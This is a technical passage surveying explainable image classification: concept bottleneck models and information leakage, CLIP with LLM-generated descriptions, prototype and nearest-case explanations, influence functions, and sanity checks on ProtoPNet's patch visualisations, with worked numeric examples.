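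Attributes also made the model more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one type of scenery in training and another in testing. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent and the joint model's to 51.8 per cent. Many species share each attribute, so it appears against many backgrounds during training, and the model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

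### The right features with the wrong weights

Suppose two such models label the same photograph "red-bellied woodpecker" on the basis of three attributes. The numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Value | Weight in model A | Contribution | Weight in model B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red crown | 0.9 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| barred back | 0.8 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| pale belly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
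| Class score | | | 3.90 | | 3.90 |

Both models would give the explanation "red crown, barred back, pale belly", and an ornithologist would accept it. But model B gets 83 per cent of its score from the belly, and many species have a pale belly. If the bird hides its belly against a trunk in the next photograph and the belly value drops to 0.1, the score is still 3.5 in model A but only 1.3 in model B, where a rival species with a score of 3 would outscore it.

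Printing the contributions next to the features would expose this fault. But the contributions to a single species can still mislead, because the label depends only on how its score compares with those of rival species, as in ProtoPNet. If an engineer added 5 to the weight of "pale belly" for all 200 species, every class score for the first photograph would rise by 2.5. "Pale belly" would become the largest contribution in model A's explanation, at 3.0, yet the softmax probabilities would stay the same. The explanation therefore also needs to show the weights for rival species.

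### Attribute scores that carry more than their names

All this assumes that the 0.5 for "pale belly" is about the belly. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that such an assumption can fail. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two attributes, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a classifier given only those answers could do no better than 50 per cent. Their model reached 69 per cent, so its scores for the two attributes must have carried other information about the digits.

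The extra information came from the model's degrees of confidence. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also carries information about the shape of digits that are not fours. Researchers use the term leakage when attribute scores carry information about the label that the attributes themselves do not contain. Leakage occurred here even though the attribute network was trained without the odd and even labels, so sequential training does not prevent it.

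Leakage can also distort the weights. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task in which the label was positive if at least two of three independent properties were present. They gave a jointly trained model only two of the three as attributes. It ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99.9 per cent of the time, while a network given the true values of the two attributes did so 87.5 per cent of the time. The model's attribute scores had encoded much of the information about the missing property. In these experiments, the learned weights also made one attribute look more important than it was.

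Leakage can be measured as the difference between the information a predicted attribute gives about the label and the information the true attribute gives. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a value of 0.052 for a concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each attribute by a vector instead of one number. A third design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its attributes, so a low value does not prove that a model uses the named features to predict the label.

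### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested how well a bird's species can be identified from its attributes alone. They trained classifiers on the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. Concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70 per cent. The 37.5 per cent figure is not a strict ceiling, because only one annotator described each photograph and yes-or-no answers lose detail, but the gap is still large.

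Part of the gap comes from how Koh and colleagues prepared the training labels. To reduce annotators' errors, they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings", even if the wings are hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the annotator was certain. A model that reported only what was visible in each photograph would therefore match about 82 per cent of the labels. The 97 per cent in the original experiments is not necessarily a sign of quality, because a model can reach it by recognising the species and then listing the attributes that usually go with it. Such a model infers the features from the species, although its explanation presents the species as inferred from the features.

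Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each attribute score could depend on, to see where the extra information enters. With an ordinary network, a simple classifier identified the species from the attribute scores 72 per cent of the time. When each score came from a single square of 33 by 33 pixels, accuracy fell to 43 per cent, close to what the annotations support. Smaller squares lowered accuracy further but also made the attributes harder to recognise, so reduced leakage does not explain all of the drop. Joint training on the small squares raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent and reduced attribute accuracy from 90 to 71 per cent.

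Small squares did not guarantee that the model used the right part of the photograph. With species-level labels, the highest score for a head attribute was near the head in 80 per cent of cases, but the highest score for a body attribute was near the body in only 18 per cent. The model mostly scored body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on annotations of individual photographs changed these figures to 59 per cent for heads and 46 per cent for bodies. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases but lowered the attribute score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person could not have learned from the attribute scores why the prediction changed.

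One proposed remedy is to round each score to yes or no before computing the label, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding removes the degrees of confidence that revealed the odd digits. In the bird audit, when the model had learned from species-level labels, rounding reduced the species accuracy recoverable from the scores only from 69.0 to 68.5 per cent. Each species has its own combination of 112 answers, so even yes-or-no answers can identify the species.

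*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the attribute labels among the training photographs, so they carry no information about the images or the species, and retraining the model. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. The paper's own design, which models how attributes depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" model, which uses no human attribute annotations, leaked strongly.

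### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to them loses accuracy. On CUB, a model restricted to 22 attributes identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A model with the same attributes and 500 unnamed channels identified 73.3 per cent and predicted the attributes about as well as the restricted model.

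The usual worry about a model with unnamed channels is that it will ignore the named attributes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that correcting an attribute by hand can make a leaky model less accurate, because the true value overwrites the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga addresses both problems by penalizing label errors that remain after true attribute values replace the predicted ones. With this penalty, the model with unnamed channels improved when it received correct attributes. For each species, an average of 4.31 of its five largest weights were also among the strict model's five largest, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starting points.

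This is good evidence that the leaky model picks out much the same attributes, but weaker evidence about how much they contribute to a score. The comparison covers only the five largest weights, and the hundreds of smaller ones could together contribute more. The unnamed channels must also account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and an explanation in named attributes would leave them out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model explains no more and is much less accurate. That is reasonable as long as the person knows how much is missing. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be harmless, but want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the attributes.

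### Written descriptions and random words

Concept bottleneck models usually need thousands of annotated attributes. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class. For "hen", as *LLMs as Visual Explainers* (2023) relates, the answers included two legs, a small body, and red, brown or white feathers. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, then compares the photograph with each description. It places images and texts in the same latent space, and the class score is the average similarity:

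score(c) = (1/n) · Σ cos(image, "c, which has feature i")

where n is the number of features written for class c. The features most similar to the photograph serve as the explanation. Accuracy also improves, which seems to show that the features help. However, every description contains the name of the class as well.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the features with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj". They also tried giving each class another class's feature list. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

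| Text added to the class name | CUB | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51.28 | 57.34 |
| features from GPT-3 | 52.47 | 58.56 |
| random words and characters | 52.38 | 58.57 |
| features of another class | 52.52 | 55.03 |

Random text raised the average as much as real features did. Roth and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from averaging several versions of the class name, which reduces the effect of any one wording. The features did affect CLIP's accuracy, since swapping the lists between classes lowered the average by 3.5 points, and by almost 10 on satellite images. But on birds, accuracy was just as high when each species was given another species' features, so an explanation that listed "red crown" would have cited a feature that made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. Even introducing each bird as a kind of "land use" gave 52.62 per cent,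 slightly more than introducing it as a "bird".

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) changed the test so that random text could no longer help. Only one description includes the class name. The others describe the class without naming it, such as "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. For each photograph, their method finds the most likely classes and keeps the descriptions that best separate them. For example, "sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" does not. With five selected descriptions per class, accuracy on CUB was 53.8 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent using GPT-3's lists of up to 13 descriptions.

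So written features can help somewhat if someone selects the ones that distinguish between classes. This qualifies the result of Roth and colleagues but does not overturn it, because the gain came from selection and the unselected lists remained weak. The selection also relies on labelled reference photographs, so some of the two-point gain may reflect what those photographs reveal about CLIP rather than GPT-3's information about birds.

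### Departures from the typical mixture

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) presents prototypical concept-based explanation (PCX), a post-hoc method that examines the features a trained network already uses. PCX traces a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the channels of a late layer. Each channel's share in the decision is called its relevance. People work out what a channel stands for by looking at training images in which it was especially relevant.

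Each image has a list of relevances. For every class, PCX groups the training images' lists into one or more clusters, and the centre of each cluster is a typical mixture. Dreyer and colleagues call this a prototype, though it describes a way of reaching the decision rather than part of an image. Subtracting the typical mixture from a new image's list shows what is unusual. If a typical flamingo has relevances of 0.4 for red, 0.3 for feathers and 0.1 for water, and a new photograph has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the differences are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. In a real example, the network relied less on red and more on water than usual to recognise a flamingo.

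Because this compares proportions, it is closer than a list of features to what a person has to judge. But it compares each decision with the network's typical decisions for that class, which may themselves rely on the wrong features. For the class "carton", the most characteristic feature was a Chinese watermark printed over many of the training images, so a carton recognised by its watermark would count as typical. Somebody who knows about cartons therefore has to inspect the typical mixtures of features before using them to approve new decisions.

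PCX also identifies images that don't belong to any known class. With networks trained on CUB, it ranked a bird photograph as more typical than an unrelated image about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a standard method based on the softmax. On two more general datasets, another method did slightly better than PCX. Dreyer and colleagues caution that the clusters become unreliable when a class has few examples. This matters for CUB, which has only about 60 photographs per species, including test images.

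### Class-defining features matched to training images

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) makes typical features part of the decision. In its B-cos network, the calculation of each feature's value for a given image reduces to a weighted sum of the image's pixels. The weights change from image to image, but they show exactly which regions produced the value.

For each class, COMiX selects the features with the highest mutual information, meaning those whose values best reveal whether an image belongs to the class. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

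1. It finds the nearest training image overall and takes its label as a first guess.
2. It looks up the defining features of that class.
3. For each feature, it finds the training images with the closest values on that feature alone.
4. Each of these images votes for its own label, and the majority wins.

The explanation shows the voters, with the relevant region marked in both images. It does not name the features, so a person still has to work out what the regions have in common. Every vote counts equally, so the person can find the proportions by counting, but a decisive feature has no more influence than a marginal one. The votes also depend on the first guess. If it is wrong, they are cast on features that define the wrong species. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

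They also prove that the explanation is sufficient, meaning that two images with the same explanation must receive the same predictions. The proof assumes that every vote agrees with the first guess, which is not true of one of their own examples, a Bombay cat with seven votes from Bombay cats and one from a boxer dog. On CUB, the voting lowered accuracy by about five points, from 79.2 per cent for the B-cos network without it to 74.1 per cent for COMiX.

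### How many features people can use

Dreyer and colleagues note that an explanation may involve hundreds of concepts and overwhelm the reader. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how many concepts human participants could handle. They concluded that an explanation should use no more than 32, because explanations with more are much less useful in practice. Many of the methods they reviewed use hundreds or even thousands. They also found that networks often have more trouble learning the concepts than learning the classes the concepts are supposed to explain.

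The original bird model's 112 attributes are three and a half times the limit, and listing all its weights for the 200 species would take 22,400 numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga's 22 attributes are within the limit, but the strict model identified fewer than half of the birds with them. Shortening the list therefore makes it easier to read but also makes the model more likely to rely on information that the list does not name.

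## Retrieving the most similar training example

A nearest case needs neither stored parts nor a list of named features. An engineer produces such an explanation in four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network and record its output for every training image.
2. Choose a distance or similarity measure for comparing these outputs.
3. Run the new image through the network and search the training set for the closest recorded output.
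4. Show that training image with its label.

Which images count as similar depends on the layer at which they are compared. Comparing raw pixels doesn't involve the network at all, and two photographs with the same sky and branch may be closer than two of the same species. The first layers respond to edges and colours. The last hidden layer, from which the network computes the class scores, responds mainly to features that distinguish the classes, so the nearest image there may match the species but differ in pose, age or plumage.

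The measure matters as much as the layer. Suppose the new image has the latent vector (1, 1) and the training set contains three images:

| Training image | Squared Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1.00 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | 82 | 0.71 | 10 |

Each measure selects a different image. Euclidean distance compares the vectors' values directly. Cosine similarity compares only their directions, or the proportions among their values. The dot product also grows with a vector's length, so an image with very large values can score highest even if it has little in common with the query.

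The engineer also decides which images to search. Many systems search only images with the predicted label, so the retrieved image always matches the prediction. If the closest image overall shows another species, the viewer doesn't see it and misses a useful warning.

### Letting the neighbours decide

Most retrieved cases are post-hoc, but Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, made the neighbours part of the decision. They train an ordinary network and store the output of every layer for all training inputs. For a new input x, they find the 75 nearest training inputs at each layer by cosine similarity. They then count the neighbours that disagree with each candidate label j:

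α(x, j) = sum over all layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j

A high count means that the training data give little support to the label. To judge whether a count is unusually high, Papernot and McDaniel compute the same count for several hundred labelled inputs kept out of training. The share of these inputs with a count at least as high is the label's p-value. They predict the label with the highest p-value and call that p-value the prediction's credibility.

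Suppose the network's four layers give 300 neighbours for a handwritten digit, of which 270 are fours and 20 are nines. The count of neighbours with a different label is 30 for "four" and 280 for "nine". If 450 of 750 held-out digits have a count of 30 or more, "four" has a credibility of 0.6. If only three have a count of 280 or more, the p-value of "nine" is 0.004.

This procedure hardly changed accuracy, which was 99.1 per cent on handwritten digits, against 99.2 for the network alone, and 93.6 per cent on traffic signs, against 93.4. It was also better at recognising inputs unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit network pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6 per cent, whereas the softmax gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33 per cent. They also found several test images that the dataset's makers had mislabelled, by looking at images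 whose neighbours strongly supported a different label.

The neighbours are a built-in explanation, but every layer has 75 of them, so any display has to leave most of them out. Papernot and McDaniel give the example of a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known network labelled "basketball". They displayed the ten training images labelled "basketball" that were nearest to the photograph at the last hidden layer. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket", and the neighbours were white tennis players on green lawns. They conjecture that the ball contributed to the first label, in addition to any effect of skin colour.

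The cropping supports this conjecture better than the neighbours do. Like Obama, the basketball players had a ball, white clothing and a similar arm position, and most had a similar skin colour. The pictures alone don't show which of these similarities mattered. All ten neighbours were basketball images because the search was restricted to that class.

### Weighting the search by contributions

Which training case is nearest to a query depends on how the features are weighted, and a photograph of the retrieved case does not show the weights. Suppose a query lies at (0, 0), case A at (1, 3) and case B at (2, 1), where the first number describes the head and the second the wing. With equal weights, the squared distance is 1 + 9 = 10 for A and 4 + 1 = 5 for B, so B is nearest. If the head has a weight of 4 and the wing a weight of 0.25, the distance is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 for A and 16 + 0.25 = 16.25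 for B, so A is nearest. Someone who is shown A might praise the network for finding a similar wing, although A was retrieved because the wing had little weight.

It therefore makes sense to take the weights from the network. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, describe a twin system, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a separate case-based system uses the network's weights to retrieve examples from the same training data. For example, if the network's estimate of a house price depends more on location than on floor space, the retrieval should favour houses in a similar location. The weights can be global, with one set for all inputs, or local, with a new set for each input.

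Kenny and Keane compared ways of extracting the weights. Their own method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), described in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), searches by comparing contributions instead of features. If the class score is a weighted sum, the contribution of feature i is again its value times its weight for the predicted class, wᵢ. For two inputs with the same predicted class, the squared distance between their contributions is the sum of wᵢ² · (difference in feature i)². The weights of 4 and 0.25 in the example above would come from a network that gives the head a weight of 2 and the wing a weight of 0.5. When several layers lie between the features and the score, a feature has no single weight. Kenny and Keane then estimate the contributions with methods such as DeepLIFT, which traces the score back through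 the layers, much as PCX does.

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) explain in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that most other retrieval methods compare the network's unit activations without these weights. Comparing contributions instead favours training cases that the network assigns to the same class for similar reasons.

To evaluate the weights, Kenny and Keane chose a label by a vote among the nearest cases and measured how often it matched the network's. On seven tabular datasets, average agreement was 91.1 per cent without weights and 99.0 per cent with DeepLIFT contributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, agreement rose from 81.1 to 99.7 per cent. With a much larger network trained beforehand on other images, it rose from 70.5 to 98.4 per cent.

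Agreement is an easy test to pass, though, because COLE computes each case's contributions for the class that the network predicts for that case, so the vectors already carry information about the prediction. Kenny and Keane also removed training cases that the network misclassified, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they kept them. High agreement shows that the search returns cases to which the network gives the same label. The viewer also relies on the nearest photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker being a better explanation than the fiftieth nearest, which agreement does not show.

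Individual cases can still be informative. The digit network misread a "6" as a "0", and the three nearest cases were all zeros that looked like sixes. This suggests that the error came from unusual training examples, so an engineer could start by checking those. A case with a different label can also help. For a correctly recognised "4", the nearest case from another class was a "9", and a map of the most important feature highlighted the gap at the top of the "4", which is closed in a "9". Showing this case alongside a matching one lets the viewer compare the two classes.

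Two implementations of COLE can show different cases for the same prediction. DEEL's *COLE*, a documentation page for the software library Xplique, describes three steps: compute how important each feature is for the output, multiply the features by their importance, and search for the nearest training examples in the resulting space. The user chooses the layer, the distance and the method of estimating importance. By default the software uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, whereas DeepLIFT performed best in the 2019 experiments.

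*NObSP* (2026) compares contribution vectors by cosine similarity. A decision with contributions of 4 from the head and 2 from the wing counts as identical to one with contributions of 2 and 1, because the head supplies two-thirds of the total in both. This measure suits people who want to know whether the network combined the elements in the usual proportions. But it ignores the size of the contributions, so it may explain a confident decision with a case that the network barely got right.

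### The most influential example

The most similar training example may have had little influence on the network. Suppose the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of the same woodpecker, and a new photograph closely resembles both. Removing one before training would hardly change the network, because it would still learn from the other.

The influence of a training example is the change in the network's error on the query when that example is left out:

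influence of i = loss after training without i − loss after training with all examples

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the label. If leaving one photograph out of training lowers the probability of "red-bellied woodpecker" from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, and the photograph's influence is the increase, about 0.41. A negative influence means the network would do better on this query without the example.

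Measuring influence directly would mean training the network again for each of the roughly 6,000 training photographs in CUB. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed for this purpose in 2017, estimate it from the finished network. As Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set it out, the estimate is

g(query) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

up to a constant factor. The gradient g lists how much the loss on an example changes when each parameter of the network changes slightly. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the finished parameters. Multiplying its inverse by g(i) estimates how the parameters would shift if example i were missing, and multiplying the result by g(query) estimates what that shift would do to the loss on the query.

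Influential examples can help someone repair a model, for instance by revealing a wrongly labelled photograph behind an error, but they are a poor way to show what an input looks like. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions kept returning the same few training images for many queries, because those images had unusually large gradients. An example has a large gradient when the network still fits it badly, so these images tend to be odd.

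### Basic checks for similarity measures

Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures on six datasets of images, texts and tables. Their first check compares a trained network with one whose parameters are random. A measure should rank the training examples differently for the two networks, since otherwise it does not depend on what the network learned. The second check requires the nearest example to have the label the network predicted. For the third check, they merged the original classes at random into two large classes, so that cats and frogs might share a label, and trained the network on the merged labels. The nearest example to a cat should still be a cat. The table gives average success rates in per cent for half of the measures.

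| Measure | Depends on the trained network | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | no | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | yes | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | yes | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | not on every dataset | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | not on every dataset | 57.9 | 28.4 |
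| Influence function | yes | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Cosine of gradients | yes | 99.6 | 75.3 |

The last hidden layer was much better than the raw input at finding an example of the right class. But when cats and frogs shared a label, it was no better at finding a cat for a cat. Using all the layers recovered some of this detail, but on some datasets the resulting ranking stayed much the same when the network was random, so part of the resemblance did not come from training. The dot product did badly because, as in the earlier example, a few long vectors scored highest in most of the comparisons.

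The cosine of gradients passed all three checks, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. They explain its success with a simple linear classifier, for which the measure splits into two factors:

cos(residual, residual′) · cos(input, input′)

The residual is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Suppose a classifier gives an image labelled "cat" probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. The residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). An image labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has the residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and the cosine between the two is −0.79. The cosine is never negative for two images with the same label. The measure therefore uses the training labels directly, which gives it a large advantage in the second check over measures that use only the network's internal outputs.

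Whether a good measure should always pass that check is also debatable. Hanawa and colleagues argue on grounds of plausibility that an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" looks wrong and may lead people to stop using an accurate model. But if the network places a dog closest to the image, showing the dog is faithful and lets the viewer see that the decision was doubtful. Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score relies on such disagreements. A measure that always finds a matching label is more convincing, but it gives the viewer less chance to catch a mistake.

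Hanawa and colleagues stress that the three checks are minimum requirements. A measure can pass them all and still weight the head and wing quite differently from the network. COLE was not among the 14 measures, so these results do not show whether weighting by contributions would do better than comparing gradients.

### Highlighting the parts that match

One remedy is to mark which part of the retrieved case resembles which part of the query. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, developed two algorithms that do this for a finished network. The first works on the grid of latent vectors in a convolutional network:

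1. Find the patch of the query that contributes most to the predicted class.
2. Retrieve the 50 nearest training images.
3. Compare the query's patch with every patch of these images that is itself important to the network's decision, and choose the closest by Euclidean distance.
4. Draw a box around both patches.

Repeating the procedure for the next most important patches gives several matched parts. Step 3 considers only important patches so that the algorithm doesn't choose one that looks similar but had no effect on the class. Kenny and colleagues recommend considering only patches at least a fifth as important as the image's most important patch.

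The second algorithm divides images into superpixels, which are small regions of similar adjacent pixels. It hides everything except one region, enlarges that region and runs it through the network to get a latent vector. This also works for vision transformers, but an explanation takes about 60 seconds instead of two seconds.

In one example, a network labelled a leopard as a cheetah, and the boxes linked its spots and body parts to those of cheetahs in the training set. In another, a network labelled a zebra as a fence. The boxes linked the blue background and the grass to photographs of fences, a connection that a viewer would otherwise have had to guess. This suggests that the network had learned to associate fences with their usual surroundings.

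Kenny and colleagues tested whether the boxes marked regions that the networks used. They hid the highlighted region of a test image, or hid everything else, and measured the change in the class score. Class activation maps, which multiply the latent values at each position by the weights of the predicted class, did best. But on ImageNet, hiding a small region had little effect, and the superpixel methods did worse than choosing regions at random. Kenny and colleagues suspect that the outline of a hidden superpixel still reveals the object's shape.

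They also hid the superpixels marked as important in the training images, trained the networks further on these images and measured accuracy on intact test images. On CUB, accuracy was 45.9 per cent after they hid the marked superpixels and 61.6 per cent after they hid random ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.7 and 68.4 per cent. The marked superpixels therefore contain information that the networks need, especially for birds.

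Kenny and colleagues describe the box in the retrieved image as the place where the network learned the feature, but their experiments do not establish this. Hiding regions in all the training images shows that such regions matter together, not that the network learned about spots from this particular photograph. Showing that would require measuring the photograph's influence on the network, and the algorithm searches only for similarity. Like ProtoPNet's crops, the boxes show where the images are alike, but not in what respect or how much the likeness affected the decision. Kenny and colleagues also tested the boxes on people, whose ratings changed mainly for ambiguous images.

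### Adjusting the case step by step

Showing how much each difference matters is the aim of a method that Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, borrowed from estate agents. An agent who values a house looks up the price of a similar house that was sold recently, called a comparable, and adjusts it for each difference. A fixed amount per square foot is often too crude, since an extra bathroom or an extra mile from the centre does not always change the price by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore follow the predictions of an AI model from the comparable to the house in question, preferably changing one attribute at a time. Their interface shows an example, given here in thousands of dollars:

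| Change to the comparable | Adjustment | Price so far |
|---|---|---|
| none (actual sale price) | | 600.0 |
| living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −76.8 | 523.2 |
| condition from 3 to 4 | +2.8 | 525.9 |
| distance to the centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +44.8 | 570.7 |

A second comparable, sold for 710, came to 662.3 after its adjustments. The average of the two adjusted prices, weighted by similarity, was 620.2.

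The path consists of straight segments, which an optimiser fits to the model's predictions. The optimiser minimises both the error in following the model and four penalties that make the path easier to read. The penalties discourage changing many attributes in one step, changing the same attribute twice, reversing direction, and taking steps of very unequal size. Zhang and colleagues found that strengthening any of the four made the path less faithful to the model, so an engineer has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for readability.

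For house prices, the stepwise estimates were closer to the model's predictions than those from unadjusted comparables, a linear regression through the comparables, or fixed-rate adjustments. Results for salaries and energy use were similar. People who saw the stepwise adjustments also made more accurate estimates. All the methods became less faithful as the comparables became less similar to the house.

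Unlike a photograph of the nearest case, the table lets a reader question the weighting. According to the table, moving the house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to the centre adds 44,800 dollars to its price, a figure an estate agent would doubt. The fault may lie in the price model or in the path fitted to it, and the interface gives some reason to suspect the path. The model valued the comparable at 554,400 dollars and the house being priced at 504,600, a difference of 49,800, but the three adjustments lower the price by only 29,200. For the second comparable, the model's valuations differ by 125,400 dollars and the adjustments total 47,700. The method was more faithful than its rivals on average, but in this example it left out a good part of the difference it was meant to explain.

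The size of each step can also depend on the order. Suppose a model multiplies floor area by a price per square metre. The comparable has 100 square metres at 1,000 dollars, for a total of 100,000 dollars, and the house has 200 at 1,500, for a total of 300,000. If the area changes first, each step adds 100,000 dollars. If the price per square metre changes first, that step adds 50,000 and the area then adds 150,000. The penalty on unequal steps would favour the first order because its steps are equal, although both orders describe the model correctly.

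Zhang and colleagues' method also needs named attributes that can change one at a time. A photograph of a bird doesn't come with these, so a model, such as a concept bottleneck model, would have to supply them. The adjustments would then be only as trustworthy as that model's attribute scores.

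## Checking that the network used the parts it shows

When ProtoPNet shows a box around a bird's head next to a boxed head from a training photograph, its calculation doesn't guarantee that the score came from the pixels inside the boxes. It also doesn't guarantee that the network matched the two heads for a visible reason, such as a red crown on both. A person who sees the boxes will naturally assume the first and probably the second, and researchers have tested both assumptions on ProtoPNet and its successors.

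### How the box comes about

ProtoPNet's box surrounds the top 5 per cent of pixels on the enlarged similarity map. Before enlargement the map has only 49 values, and the software fills in the rest by drawing smooth curves between them (cubic interpolation). Five per cent of the photograph is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 by 50 square. The rule always selects this many pixels, whether the score depended on a speck or on the whole bird, so the size of the box does not show how much of the picture mattered. ProtoTree sets every value except the highest to zero before enlarging the map, which gives a single compact spot.

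Both displays assume that each latent vector describes the square of the photograph at the same position. But Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that the vector may depend on the entire photograph. After two layers of 3 by 3 filters, each result depends on 5 by 5 pixels, because the second layer combines nine neighbouring results of the first. If the network then halves the grid by merging each 2 by 2 block, two more such layers increase this area to 14 by 14 pixels. ProtoPNet halves the grid five times, and a base network such as ResNet-50 has about fifty layers, so the area that can affect a vector in the final grid, called its receptive field, can be larger than the photograph. ProtoPNet's code computes the receptive field but does not use it for the display.

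Distant pixels may have very little effect on the score, so a wide receptive field does not prove that the box is wrong. The only way to find out how much effect they have is to measure it.

### Deleting the pixels that should matter

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the display in four steps:

1. Find the position in the grid where a prototype has its highest similarity score.
2. Rank the pixels of the photograph by their supposed importance for this score.
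3. Colour the most important pixels black, in steps of 0.1 per cent, up to 2 per cent of the photograph.
4. After each step, divide the new score at the same position by the original score.

If the ranking is right, the ratio falls quickly towards 0. If the ratio stays near 1, the blacked-out pixels contributed little to the match. Xu-Darme and colleagues stopped at 2 per cent of the image, about the area of one of the 49 squares, because networks can behave unpredictably when large parts of an image are missing.

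They compared the enlarged map with two methods that trace the score back through the network. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over ten copies of the photograph with random noise added. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) introduced in *This looks more like that*, divides the score among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. For example, if a unit with a relevance of 4 received three quarters of its input from one unit and a quarter from another, the first is given a relevance of 3 and the second 1.

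In one example, blackening the pixels chosen by the enlarged map hardly changed the score. Blackening the 1 per cent of pixels chosen by SmoothGrads, or the 0.5 per cent chosen by PRP, reduced the score to about 2 per cent of its original value. A shorter version of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), added a random ranking for comparison. The table shows the percentage of the score that remained, averaged over all deletion steps. Both networks used ResNet-50, and lower values mean the method was better at finding the pixels that affected the score.

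| Ranking | ProtoPNet, prototypes | ProtoPNet, test images | ProtoTree, prototypes | ProtoTree, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged map | 39 | 71 | 98 | 95 |
| SmoothGrads | 37 | 66 | 91 | 82 |
| PRP | 31 | 61 | 78 | 65 |
| Random | 77 | 93 | 99 | 98 |

ProtoTree's display was hardly better than a random choice of pixels. ProtoPNet's was much better than random and not far behind PRP, but its task was easier because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a rough box would seldom miss it. Random deletion also lowered the scores of ProtoPNet's prototypes by 23 per cent, so part of every drop in that column is probably a reaction to black pixels in general.

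### False signs of bias, and hidden ones

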